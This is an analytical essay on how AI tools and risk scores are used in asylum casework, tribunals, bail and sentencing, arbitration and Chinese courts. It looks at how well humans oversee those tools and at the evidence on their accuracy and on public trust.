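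Caseworkers commonly test whether a claimant's accounts are consistent. Claimants have a short screening interview and later a longer, substantive one, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*, so the caseworker has at least two accounts to compare. In November 2023 the Home Office refused the claims of two Honduran sisters who said a gang had threatened them. It called their accounts "inconsistent and unsupported by documentary evidence", The Independent reported.

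People also contradict themselves for innocent reasons, including poor interpreting, trauma and confusion over dates. A caseworker needs to read an answer in context to distinguish these contradictions from fabrication.

Suppose an Ethiopian woman says at her screening interview that police detained her in 2014. At the substantive interview she says it was November 2021. When the interviewer points out the difference, she explains that she first gave the year in the Ethiopian calendar, which runs seven or eight years behind the Western one, and that the interpreter did not convert it.

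The interviewer then asks what happened in custody. She falls silent, asks for a break, and says the officers "bothered" her. Ten pages later she says the interpreter's word was too weak, and that one officer sexually assaulted her.

An AI summary might report that police detained her in November 2021 and that officers bothered her in custody, and both statements would match something in the transcript. But a caseworker who compares the summary with the screening record will find an unexplained gap of seven years. If a doctor's letter in the file mentions an assault, the caseworker may suspect that she added it later to strengthen her claim. The calendar, the silence and the correction take up only a few lines of the transcript, and a model could easily treat them as interruptions to the story.

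The caseworker will find those lines by reading the whole transcript carefully, but one who already doubts the claimant may read it for confirmation, or skim the pages that the summary seems to have covered. A tired caseworker reading 50 pages without AI could also miss those lines, and a good summary might point them out. AI is also not responsible for every omission, because if the interviewer did not note the silence, it never reached the transcript.

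A summary that leaves out some of the emotion might even help certain claimants. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) cites research by Bailey and colleagues on how a claimant's emotions, and the official's own feelings, affect whether the claimant seems credible. A caseworker who expects every victim to cry may judge a calm woman more fairly from a summary, but that would not make up for losing her explanation of the dates.

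Nobody has published how often the summaries lose such details. The pilot's 9% figure counts inaccurate and incomplete summaries together. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) says it is unknown whether the errors were more common for some nationalities, languages or types of case. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but said the pilot was too small to test every group.

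Software that highlights passages in the transcript, instead of summarising it, could keep caseworkers reading the original. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) compared AI summaries of legal complaints with AI highlighting inside the complaints in an experiment with 206 law students, and found that highlighting made the work more efficient. Like a summary, highlighting can miss an important line, but the line remains in the transcript for the caseworker to read.

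### The checks after the rollout

Specialists checked every summary before the rollout, but they now check a sample. Caseworkers got the search tool in July 2025. The summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Alex Norris, 2026).

The specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% of them, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. They re-examined 56 and failed 30, or 15% of the whole sample. If they chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate by this stricter count is probably between 10% and 20%.

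Open Rights Group describes both live rates as higher than the pilot's 9%, but the pilot used a different test. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, explains the live marking form, which has five criteria. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores two or below for factual consistency. The form also asks whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on that question cannot fail it, so the summary of the Ethiopian woman's interview might pass. In the pilot, by contrast, specialists removed summaries for missing information. The live figures could be higher because the tool got worse or because "not useful" is a broad category, and they may still understate omissions.

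Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 checks covered 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the group based its estimate on the average number of cases the department handles, about 17,500 a month. If the tool produced only a tenth as many summaries as the group assumed, specialists would still have checked less than 3% of them. Checking a sample can show how common errors are, but caseworkers would still have to catch nearly all the bad summaries themselves.

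Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide, and that routine quality checks assess whether they have considered every document. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing led by Sara Alsherif of Open Rights Group, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the AI's output against its source. Both can be true, since a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it line by line with a summary.

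Illingworth sees a contradiction in the Home Office's position. The tool saved 23 minutes of transcript review, so in Illingworth's view it saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because people read faster when they know the outline of a story. But the Home Office has not shown how much of the saving comes from faster reading and how much from skipped pages. It could find out by logging which pages caseworkers open and for how long.

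Caseworkers can report errors to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Given how many of the sampled summaries failed, most errors probably went unnoticed or unreported. The search tool has even less protection against errors. Norris said in April that specialists were still testing it, but by August Norris's successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

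These caseworkers were already struggling to produce good decisions. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, John Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that the Home Office had missed its quality targets for more than two years while managers concentrated on productivity. The targets are for at least 75% of interviews and decisions to earn one of the top two quality scores. Tuckett gathered this evidence before the summaries became widely available, so they did not cause the problem. The Electronic Immigration Network reports, from the same inspection, that 882 caseworkers left between April 2024 and May 2025, and that leavers had typically stayed about 11 months. New caseworkers may gain most from a summary, but they have less experience than their colleagues of what it should contain.

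The tools have not visibly sped up the system so far. According to Open Rights Group's analysis, the Home Office has made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. Staff losses or changes in priorities could explain this, so these figures do not show that AI caused the slowdown.

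### Legal challenges and inspections

The legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026 concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools is probably unlawful. It cites duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. For example, data protection law lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but asylum claimants never see the summary of their interview, so they can correct only the interview record.

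A campaign group paid for this opinion, and it does not bind any court. Claimants will find it hard to test in court because the Home Office does not tell them that it used AI. Norris defended this by saying that the Home Office had never told claimants about its processes or tools, and that adding AI had not changed that. However, older office software did not generate a new account of what the claimant said.

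Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays the Home Office's reply that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation. The department has promised to publish new evaluations. The borders inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for next year, but would not confirm that it planned an inspection. The inspectorate had already found that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied".

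A tribunal judge can correct a bad refusal on appeal, but only if the judge discovers what the summary left out. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges have trained on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot, which can produce case outlines and summaries. If a judge relies on one of these summaries, it could omit the same few lines of transcript that the first summary did.

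### Experiments on benefit appeals

Even an accurate AI summary may make a process seem less fair. Tomlinson and colleagues tested this in *The Hidden Cost of Quick Wins* (2025), which Sargeant reviews. In two experiments, they asked people across the UK to imagine an appeal to the tribunal that hears disputes over welfare benefits, and randomly assigned each person a version to read. In one experiment, 1,186 people read about either the usual process or one in which AI summarised the bundle, the file of documents for the hearing. In the other, 1,242 people read about either an ordinary hearing or one that AI recorded and summarised. A human judge decided the case in every version.

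Agreement that the process ensured fairness fell from 57.9% to 21.7% when AI summarised the file. The share who strongly agreed that the judge could make an informed decision also fell, from 33.3% to 7.5%. AI summaries of the hearing had a smaller effect. Agreement that the process was fair fell from 23.3% to 14.5%, and agreement that it allowed an informed decision fell from 30.4% to 19.0%.

The two groups that read about a process without AI gave very different fairness ratings, 57.9% and 23.3%. This may be because agreement was counted differently in the two sets of figures, so it is safer to compare results within each experiment than between them. People may also object less to an AI summary of a hearing because the judge was there.

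### The argument from voice and dignity

Procedural justice is people's sense that a process is fair, whatever its result. It includes voice, the chance to put your case to the person who decides it, and dignity, the sense that this person takes you seriously. Many of the people Tomlinson and colleagues surveyed thought AI summaries threatened both. They saw the summaries as an inappropriate shortcut for a judge, and some feared that the government could use them to manipulate cases. That fear is understandable in a benefit appeal, where the other side is a government department.

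Suppose a woman with severe arthritis writes three pages about what happens when she tries to cook a meal, and the judge receives an AI summary that reads "The appellant reports difficulty preparing food." The summary is accurate and may be enough for the right decision. But she wrote three pages because she wanted the judge to understand what her days are like. According to the argument from voice, she has lost something even if she wins. According to the argument from dignity, a judge who takes time over her account also shows her that she matters, which software cannot do for the judge.

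Some judges already skim long files, and appellants never find out. A judge who begins with a good summary might spend the hearing asking the appellant about cooking instead of looking for the right page. But the summary helps only if the judge uses it to find the appellant's own account, not if the judge reads it instead of that account.

### Surveys in Kenya, the United States and social care

People in Kenya have been less hostile. Flanagan and colleagues (2025) gave a nationally representative sample of 2,246 Kenyans a description of a judge who used legal analysis from a law clerk. Some read that the clerk was human and others that it was AI. Sargeant reports that the two groups rated the decision about equally legitimate, and that the average rating for the AI version was above the scale's midpoint.

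Kenyans may trust their courts less than British people do, or trust AI more, but the surveys also asked about different things. In the Kenyan survey, AI replaced a human clerk who analysed the law, while in the British one it summarised a person's evidence in a process that had no assistant. British respondents might also have disliked a summary by a human clerk. An experiment with a third group, who read about a human clerk's summary, would show whether people object to AI or to a judge relying on any summary.

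In a US survey of 1,800 people, Fine and colleagues (2025) described judges who used no AI, used it as a supplement, or relied on it completely. People preferred judges who used no AI, and ratings fell most when the judge relied on it completely. Black participants rated legitimacy and fairness somewhat higher than white and Hispanic participants did. Participants who thought the judge trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves, and this link was stronger among Black participants.

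Fine and colleagues suggest that some people may see AI as a remedy for human bias. The higher ratings are weak evidence for this, because they were higher overall, not only for judges who used AI. A German experiment on criminal sentencing gives the idea more support. Members of the public became more willing to accept AI in court after Ludwig and colleagues (2024) told them about unequal sentences, but the same information did not change judges' views. Asylum seekers who have met a hostile official might also prefer software, though the researchers in these studies did not ask any.

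Human review seems to matter a great deal in social care. The Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School randomly assigned 1,127 carers to one of three scenarios: a social worker took notes by hand, an AI tool called Magic Notes wrote a summary that the social worker checked, or Magic Notes wrote a summary that the social worker did not check. Meers and colleagues, also from York, found that review preserved trust in AI notes, and that people ranked unreviewed notes lower on every aspect of fairness. They also identified four groups among the public, from "enthusiasts" to "resistant", so an average can hide strong disagreement.

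This looks hard to reconcile with the British tribunal experiments, where a human judge was also in charge. The reviewer's knowledge may explain the difference. A social worker who was at the meeting can check the AI's notes against her own memory, but a judge who uses a summary to learn what is in a file can check it only by reading the file. If so, the public would trust an asylum summary more when the official who checked it had also conducted the interview. The lower stakes of note-taking could equally explain the difference.

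### What imagined scenarios cannot show

The participants in these experiments had nothing at stake. Someone who has waited a year for a benefit appeal might accept an AI summary if it brought the hearing forward by three months, or might be angrier than any survey respondent if the summary left out her illness. The scenarios also can't show whether using a summary left the judge less well informed, since people may misjudge how accurate a summary is.

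Using AI can also change people's attitudes to it without giving them better reasons for those attitudes. Hagan (2024) asked 15 American adults to use Google's Bard chatbot to deal with a fictional eviction notice. According to Sargeant, their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, although it had invented court cases and referred them to organisations in the wrong places. If courts use AI summaries for years without a scandal, the public may stop objecting, whether or not the summaries are good.

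Participants in all these surveys were told about the AI, but asylum claimants in Britain do not know whether a caseworker used an AI summary. They therefore cannot object to it, and a lack of complaints is not evidence that they accept it. Some may find out only after a refusal, when a lawyer asks for the file, and they may mind not having been told more than they mind the use of AI.

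## Risk scores given to judges in criminal cases

American judges have worked with statistical risk scores for decades, which is the longest record of judges reviewing a machine's recommendations. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. Judges may see one when they choose a sentence or set bail, which determines whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 states that used scores at sentencing, and at least seven more where some counties used them.

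### How a record becomes a score

Developers search court and police records for facts about past defendants that correlated with a new arrest, a new conviction or a missed hearing. They assign points to each fact, and a defendant's score is the total. Most tools are checklists that a clerk could add up by hand. In a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, found only one machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

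The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent tool for bail decisions, uses nine factors covering the defendant's age and criminal history, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on six-point scales, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A set of rules turns the scores and the flag into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

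Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders gave 13 points for being under 30 but only 9 for having been in jail or prison five or more times. Anyone who scored below a cutoff got a recommendation for probation, a shorter jail term or another alternative to the usual sentence.

Most of the people scored are poor. Most Americans facing felony charges can't afford a lawyer. A defendant with savings can pay cash bail and go home whatever the score. Poverty can also raise the score. Virginia's tool counted employment until a revision removed it, and heavier policing of poor neighbourhoods can give people there longer records for the same behaviour.

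The scores predict better than chance, but not very well. Researchers often report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. A systematic review of six bail tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Researchers can calculate the AUC only for people the courts released, and they usually have to count arrests or convictions instead of crimes.

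### Kentucky's bail reform

In 2011 Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the number of people released rose only a little, and the increase faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed hearings and crime by people awaiting trial also rose.

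Judges' responses to the reform varied by area. Before the reform, rural defendants were about eight percentage points more likely to be in jail before trial than urban and suburban defendants, according to Stevenson's figures in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). That gap later reversed. Rural Kentucky is whiter than the state's cities, so white defendants gained more from the new leniency.

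Treatment differed by race as well as by geography. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared Black and white defendants in Kentucky with identical scores. Recommendations for leniency widened the gap in how often the two groups got lenient bail, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others did.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced its risk score statewide in July 2002, hoping to keep the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. To find out whether judges used the score, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just above the cutoff with those just below it, who were otherwise much alike. Those just above it were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

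The score influenced judges, but they followed only 44% of its recommendations for an alternative to jail or prison. They also gave an alternative punishment to 16% of the people whom the tool had not recommended for one. Judges could easily ignore the score, because the usual jail or prison sentence still complied with the state's guidelines and they did not have to explain it. Prosecutors negotiate many of these sentences in plea deals, so the figures do not reflect judges' decisions alone.

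Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the reform. Overall incarceration did not change, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seem to have shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones.

The departures varied with defendants' age, sex, employment status and race. Defendants under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. Women and unemployed people also got more leniency. Black defendants above the cutoff were about three percentage points less likely to get an alternative punishment than comparable white defendants.

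Judges' leniency towards the young is probably deliberate, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only four. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges had aims besides preventing crime. Judges protected young defendants from a tool that rated them as higher risk because of their age, but they showed less of this leniency to Black defendants.

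Judges also used the score less over time. They followed 45–50% of recommendations for leniency in the early years and 35–40% by 2017. When other researchers asked one Virginia judge about the scores, the judge likened using them to going to psychics.

Some judges may value a score mainly as protection from blame. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges something to point to if a person they had treated leniently committed another crime, and several judges told them so. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and also found that they used scores strategically, to manage competing pressures. Using scores as protection weakens one of the main reasons for human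 review, which is to have someone who answers for the decision.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The best evidence on whether scores improve bail decisions comes from a trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff numbered cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which made the assignment effectively random. The judge then chose between release on a signature and cash bail.

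*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael and colleagues, reports that judges who saw the PSA followed it about 70% of the time, but would have agreed with it in roughly 64% of cases without seeing it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that seeing the PSA made no significant difference to how often judges wrongly demanded cash or wrongly released someone who reoffended. The same was true for men and women and across racial groups.

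The PSA alone would have done worse than the judges alone, mostly because it recommended cash bail too often. Another algorithm outperformed judges in a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) using New York City bail records. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%, assuming that judges followed its recommendations. Whether an algorithm or a judge decides better therefore depends on the tool and the court.

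*Triage Score* (2026) describes a similar trial that the PSA researchers ran in four Utah counties. Judges there decide from written documents without a live hearing, so they have less information beyond what the score already includes. Comparing the two trials could help show whether seeing the defendant makes a judge's overrides better or worse.

### Frequent overrides and poor oversight

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. They cite how often judges override the scores, and Virginia, where the score's influence shrank. They add that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the US.

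Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, is much more pessimistic about human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies require. They don't reliably spot bad recommendations, and they may apply good ones unequally. Requiring a human check can then make a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. Green would require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works.

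Green's view draws partly on experiments. In one from 2019, Green and Chen found that people who saw a risk score made better predictions than people who did not, but worse predictions than the score alone. Seeing the score also affected their predictions differently for Black and white high-risk defendants.

The review and Green can both be right, because an override rate measures how often judges disagree with a score, not whether they are right to. Suppose a tool makes recommendations for 100 defendants and gets 30 wrong. In 20 cases it recommends jail for someone who would not have reoffended, and in 10 it recommends release for someone who goes on to reoffend. A judge overrides 30 recommendations. The table shows the results for judges who differ in how well they can tell which recommendations are wrong.

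| Judge's overrides (invented numbers) | Errors corrected | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 30, chosen at random | 9 | 21 | 42 |
| 30, half of them right | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 30, two-thirds of them right | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The three judges who override the tool each reject almost a third of its recommendations, so none of them looks over-reliant. But one makes the decisions worse, and another leaves the overall error rate unchanged. Overrides reduce errors only if the judge is right in more than half of them, which is hard when the tool is right 70% of the time.

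An unchanged number of errors can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose 50 of the defendants are Black and 50 are white, and the tool makes 15 errors in each group. The judge overrides the tool 15 times in each group. For white defendants, ten overrides correct an error and five create one, which leaves ten errors. For Black defendants, five correct an error and ten create one, which leaves 20 errors and the same total of 30.

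Judges seem to vary in how often they follow risk assessment recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges followed recommendations for release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the recommendations often gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge, which the tool had already counted.

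In a 2023 working paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges and found that about 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, though some did better. The better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, and the weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will cause trouble. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac built a second, more flexible risk score and found that it did not predict which recommendations judges would reject. That suggests judges were not correcting the first score's mistakes about risk, although both scores used similar records and neither could include what a judge noticed in court.

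Overriding a risk score well is so hard partly because a judge cannot check a prediction. Court staff in Los Angeles can open a cited page to see whether the Default Assistant is right, but nothing in a defendant's file shows what that person will do next year. Judges also get lopsided feedback, because they may hear that someone they released committed a crime but never learn that someone they jailed would have caused no trouble.

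These examples count only prediction errors. A judge who spares a 19-year-old out of mercy may raise the error count and still make a defensible decision. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that judges also need some power to override when the data are wrong or the case is unusual. If a clerk has attached another man's convictions to the file, the judge should ignore the score. The judge can check the reason for that kind of override, and so could an appeal court.

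### What judges must be told, and a test of bias warnings

Courts have tried to improve review by warning judges about a score's limits. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, challenged a prison sentence because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but required a written warning with the score. The warning had to tell judges that:

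- the company treats its method as a trade secret
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin
- some studies question whether it rates too many minority defendants as high risk
- it needs constant monitoring and updating as populations change.

The court also said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must explain what else supports the sentence. A general warning like this gives a judge reason to be careful with every score, but it doesn't help the judge identify which scores are wrong.

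Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to invented candidates. Half the participants were Black and half were white, with equal numbers of men and women. The researchers built the candidates' profiles from real COMPAS records, but copied each criminal history across race and sex so that every group reoffended at the same rate.

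Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The order of the three parts varied. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts. The recommendations were right only half the time, so following them could not improve participants' decisions.

Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points when participants decided alone to 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with both the AI and the chart. The gap between male and female candidates shrank similarly. When participants denied parole, they were right 45% of the time alone, 53% with the AI and 63% with both. They agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it, and found the version with the chart harder to use.

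Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but this is doubtful because the numbers of decisions differed. With only four Black and four white candidates, a person with no bias will often do better on one group by chance. Someone who is right 60% of the time would show an average accuracy gap between the groups of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. These gaps are close to what the researchers found. They report that a simulation before the study ruled this problem out, but the match is hard to dismiss. The rise in correct denials may also be partly an artefact. Half the candidates reoffended, so a person who is right 60% of the time should be right in more than half of their denials, even when working alone.

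A fairer test would give people the same number of decisions in each part and use advice that is usually right, so that ignoring it leads to more mistakes. It would also need to involve judges, who know the law and have their own habits. In Virginia, judges kept those habits after the training that came with the score.

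## AI drafts of judgments and arbitration awards

Newer AI tools can draft a whole decision, with reasons, for a person to edit and sign, whereas a risk score gives a judge one number to weigh. The American Arbitration Association has offered such a service to businesses since November 2025, and judges in the Chinese city of Shenzhen use a language model to write the reasons for their judgments. The arbitrator sees the AI's draft before making a decision, while the Shenzhen judge decides before the model writes anything.

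### How the AI arbitrator works

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which two sides agree to let a neutral person decide their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit, has run such cases since 1926. According to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), its AI arbitrator at first took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses or a hearing. The Association trained the tool on past construction awards, about 1,400 of them according to Law360 (2025), and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

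Suppose a subcontractor claims that a builder owes it $40,000 for extra work. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the subcontractor files online and pays $2,500, which includes the human arbitrator's pay. The builder has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the subcontractor gets the $2,500 back, and the case moves to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for that. If it agrees, each side submits its arguments, contracts, invoices and emails.

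The AI then summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal sources, and the parties can correct the summaries. If the AI records that the builder approved the extra work on 3 May, when the builder's email only asked for a price, the builder can point this out before the arbitrator relies on it. Asylum claimants in Britain cannot correct AI summaries of their cases before decision-makers rely on them.

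The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association's list. According to the Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the arbitrator edits the AI's summary of the key issues and comments on its analysis of them. The AI then drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite. The signed award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft award. After the award, they can ask the arbitrator to correct only clerical, typing and calculation errors.

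The Association says that AI does not decide cases, but its rules have both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". An arbitrator who reads the whole file can still reach an independent view, but only after seeing the AI's analysis. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that arbitrators could become reviewers of a machine's output, and that automation bias would incline them to accept it.

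Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators*, a law firm's commentary, asks how often human reviewers will confirm or overturn the AI's decision. The Association could publish that figure, but as with Caddy, it would also need blind second checks to show whether the approved drafts were right.

### Forecast savings and measured results

The Association's website lists savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time as "early results". But a leaflet from the American Arbitration Association (2025) gave almost the same figures in October 2025, before the launch. Law360 called them expected savings that December, and the law firm Faegre Drinker attributes them to early testing. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the AI arbitrator had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*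 (Simson, 2026) reported that lawyers were excited about the tool, but many did not want to go first. The savings were still forecasts in March 2026, and the website now gives no count of finished cases beside them, so it is hard to tell whether that has changed.

The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the Association's estimate that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75. Comparing the midpoints of those ranges gives a cut of 44%, about twice the advertised saving. The rules allow ten business days for the builder's response, ten for each of three rounds of submissions and five for the award, a total of nine weeks without the time for comments on the AI's summaries. Parties can file early, and the Association may start its count later, but AI drafting cannot shorten the time spent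 waiting for the parties, which is much of the total.

The American Arbitration Association has extended its AI arbitrator to documents-only commercial disputes and expects it to reach consumer and employment cases eventually. In March 2026 it also launched a simulator that gives one party a predicted decision based on that party's own submissions (American Arbitration Association, 2026). In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the Association answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the AI arbitrator suits complex or subjective cases.

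### What would differ for a tenant or a consumer

The AI arbitrator's users are businesses, which tend to keep good records, can usually pay a lawyer, and choose the process themselves. A tenant or consumer might have none of these advantages.

Companies often put arbitration clauses in standard contracts, which customers accept without reading. Under the current rules, such a clause can't by itself send a dispute to the AI arbitrator, because the responding party must still agree to use it. But Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can also agree in advance, and Law360 expects contracts to start including AI options. A tenant who signed a lease with such an option would have consented on paper before she had a dispute. To give her a real choice, the Association could ask for her consent after the dispute arises and offer a human-only process at no extra cost.

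A decision on documents alone would also favour whoever has more documents. The landlord has the lease and a payment ledger, while the tenant may only remember a phone call in which the manager said she could pay late. She can correct the AI's summary, but she may not realise that the call matters. The $2,500 fee would also rule out many claims, since most American civil judgments are for small sums. The Association would presumably have to set a lower fee for consumers.

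The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* describe a fault, now fixed, that made new filings default to a binding award instead of an advisory one. A builder's lawyer would probably have noticed the wrong default, but a tenant might not have, so even the design of a form could matter more to the tenant.

If the award were wrong, she would have little recourse. American courts can overturn an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias, but generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg he doubted that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award. In January 2026 California's Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

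Gorer points out that using AI to make arbitration cheaper could help individuals and small businesses who would otherwise give up their claims, but could also create two tiers, with careful human deliberation for large claims and AI for small ones. The lower tier could still be an improvement for someone who would otherwise get no decision, provided they can refuse it.

### An award that a court annulled

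In a Quebec dispute between a care provider and a health authority, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, relied on AI without the parties' agreement. He sided with the health authority in August 2025. Every legal citation in the award was an AI hallucination, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the award in April 2026 and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

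Sheehan annulled the award on procedural grounds. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, he asked whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties had chosen, and he did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. The parties had agreed to have a particular person judge their dispute, and the arbitrator had handed part of that job to software. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that Sheehan rejected legal error as a ground because an arbitrator's error of law is not a reason for annulment.

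The invented citations revealed the arbitrator's reliance on AI. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance without such obvious signs. AI tools that check their citations will leave fewer of these signs. Parties who use the AI arbitrator know that AI will draft the award, so it is harder for them to complain about the drafting itself. But they never see the draft, so they cannot tell whether the human arbitrator rewrote it or signed it after a glance. Keeping the draft and a log of the human arbitrator's changes would give a court some evidence to inspect if a party objects.

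### Shenzhen, where the judge decides first

In Shenzhen courts, the judge first makes an initial decision, an LLM then generates reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final judgment, according to *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025). Liu and Li think this was arguably the first systematic use of an LLM by a court to write judicial opinions. They expect the pattern to last however good AI becomes, because judges remain accountable for the result.

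A judge who decides the case before an LLM drafts the reasons has no AI recommendation to defer to, which protects against one kind of over-reliance. But writing reasons partly tests the decision, because a judge who struggles to explain a result may realise that it is wrong. An LLM can write a fluent justification for almost any result, so the judge may never experience that difficulty. Liu and Li argue that the process could therefore amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed.

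Suppose a lender sues over an unpaid loan, and the borrower says he repaid it in cash. The judge disbelieves him and asks an AI model to draft the reasons. The draft correctly cites his lack of a receipt or witness. But his bank statement shows that he withdrew the same sum on the day he says he repaid the loan. A judge writing without AI would have to explain that withdrawal or deliberately leave it out. A model asked only to support the decision may not mention it, and the judge may not notice the gap in an otherwise convincing draft.

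Liu and Li tested their concern in an experiment with real judges and got mixed evidence, so the risk is plausible but not established. A court could reduce it by having the model draft reasons for both outcomes, or list the strongest evidence against the judge's decision. Reading this extra material would use up some of the time saved.

Judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to the court's own figures, reported by Zheng (2026) in the South China Morning Post. That is about three cases every working day, which leaves judges little time to spare. The court attributes the increase to an AI system it built in 2024, which courts in dozens of other Chinese cities will now adopt. But comparing two years cannot separate the effect of AI from changes in the mix of cases or pressure on judges to finish more of them.

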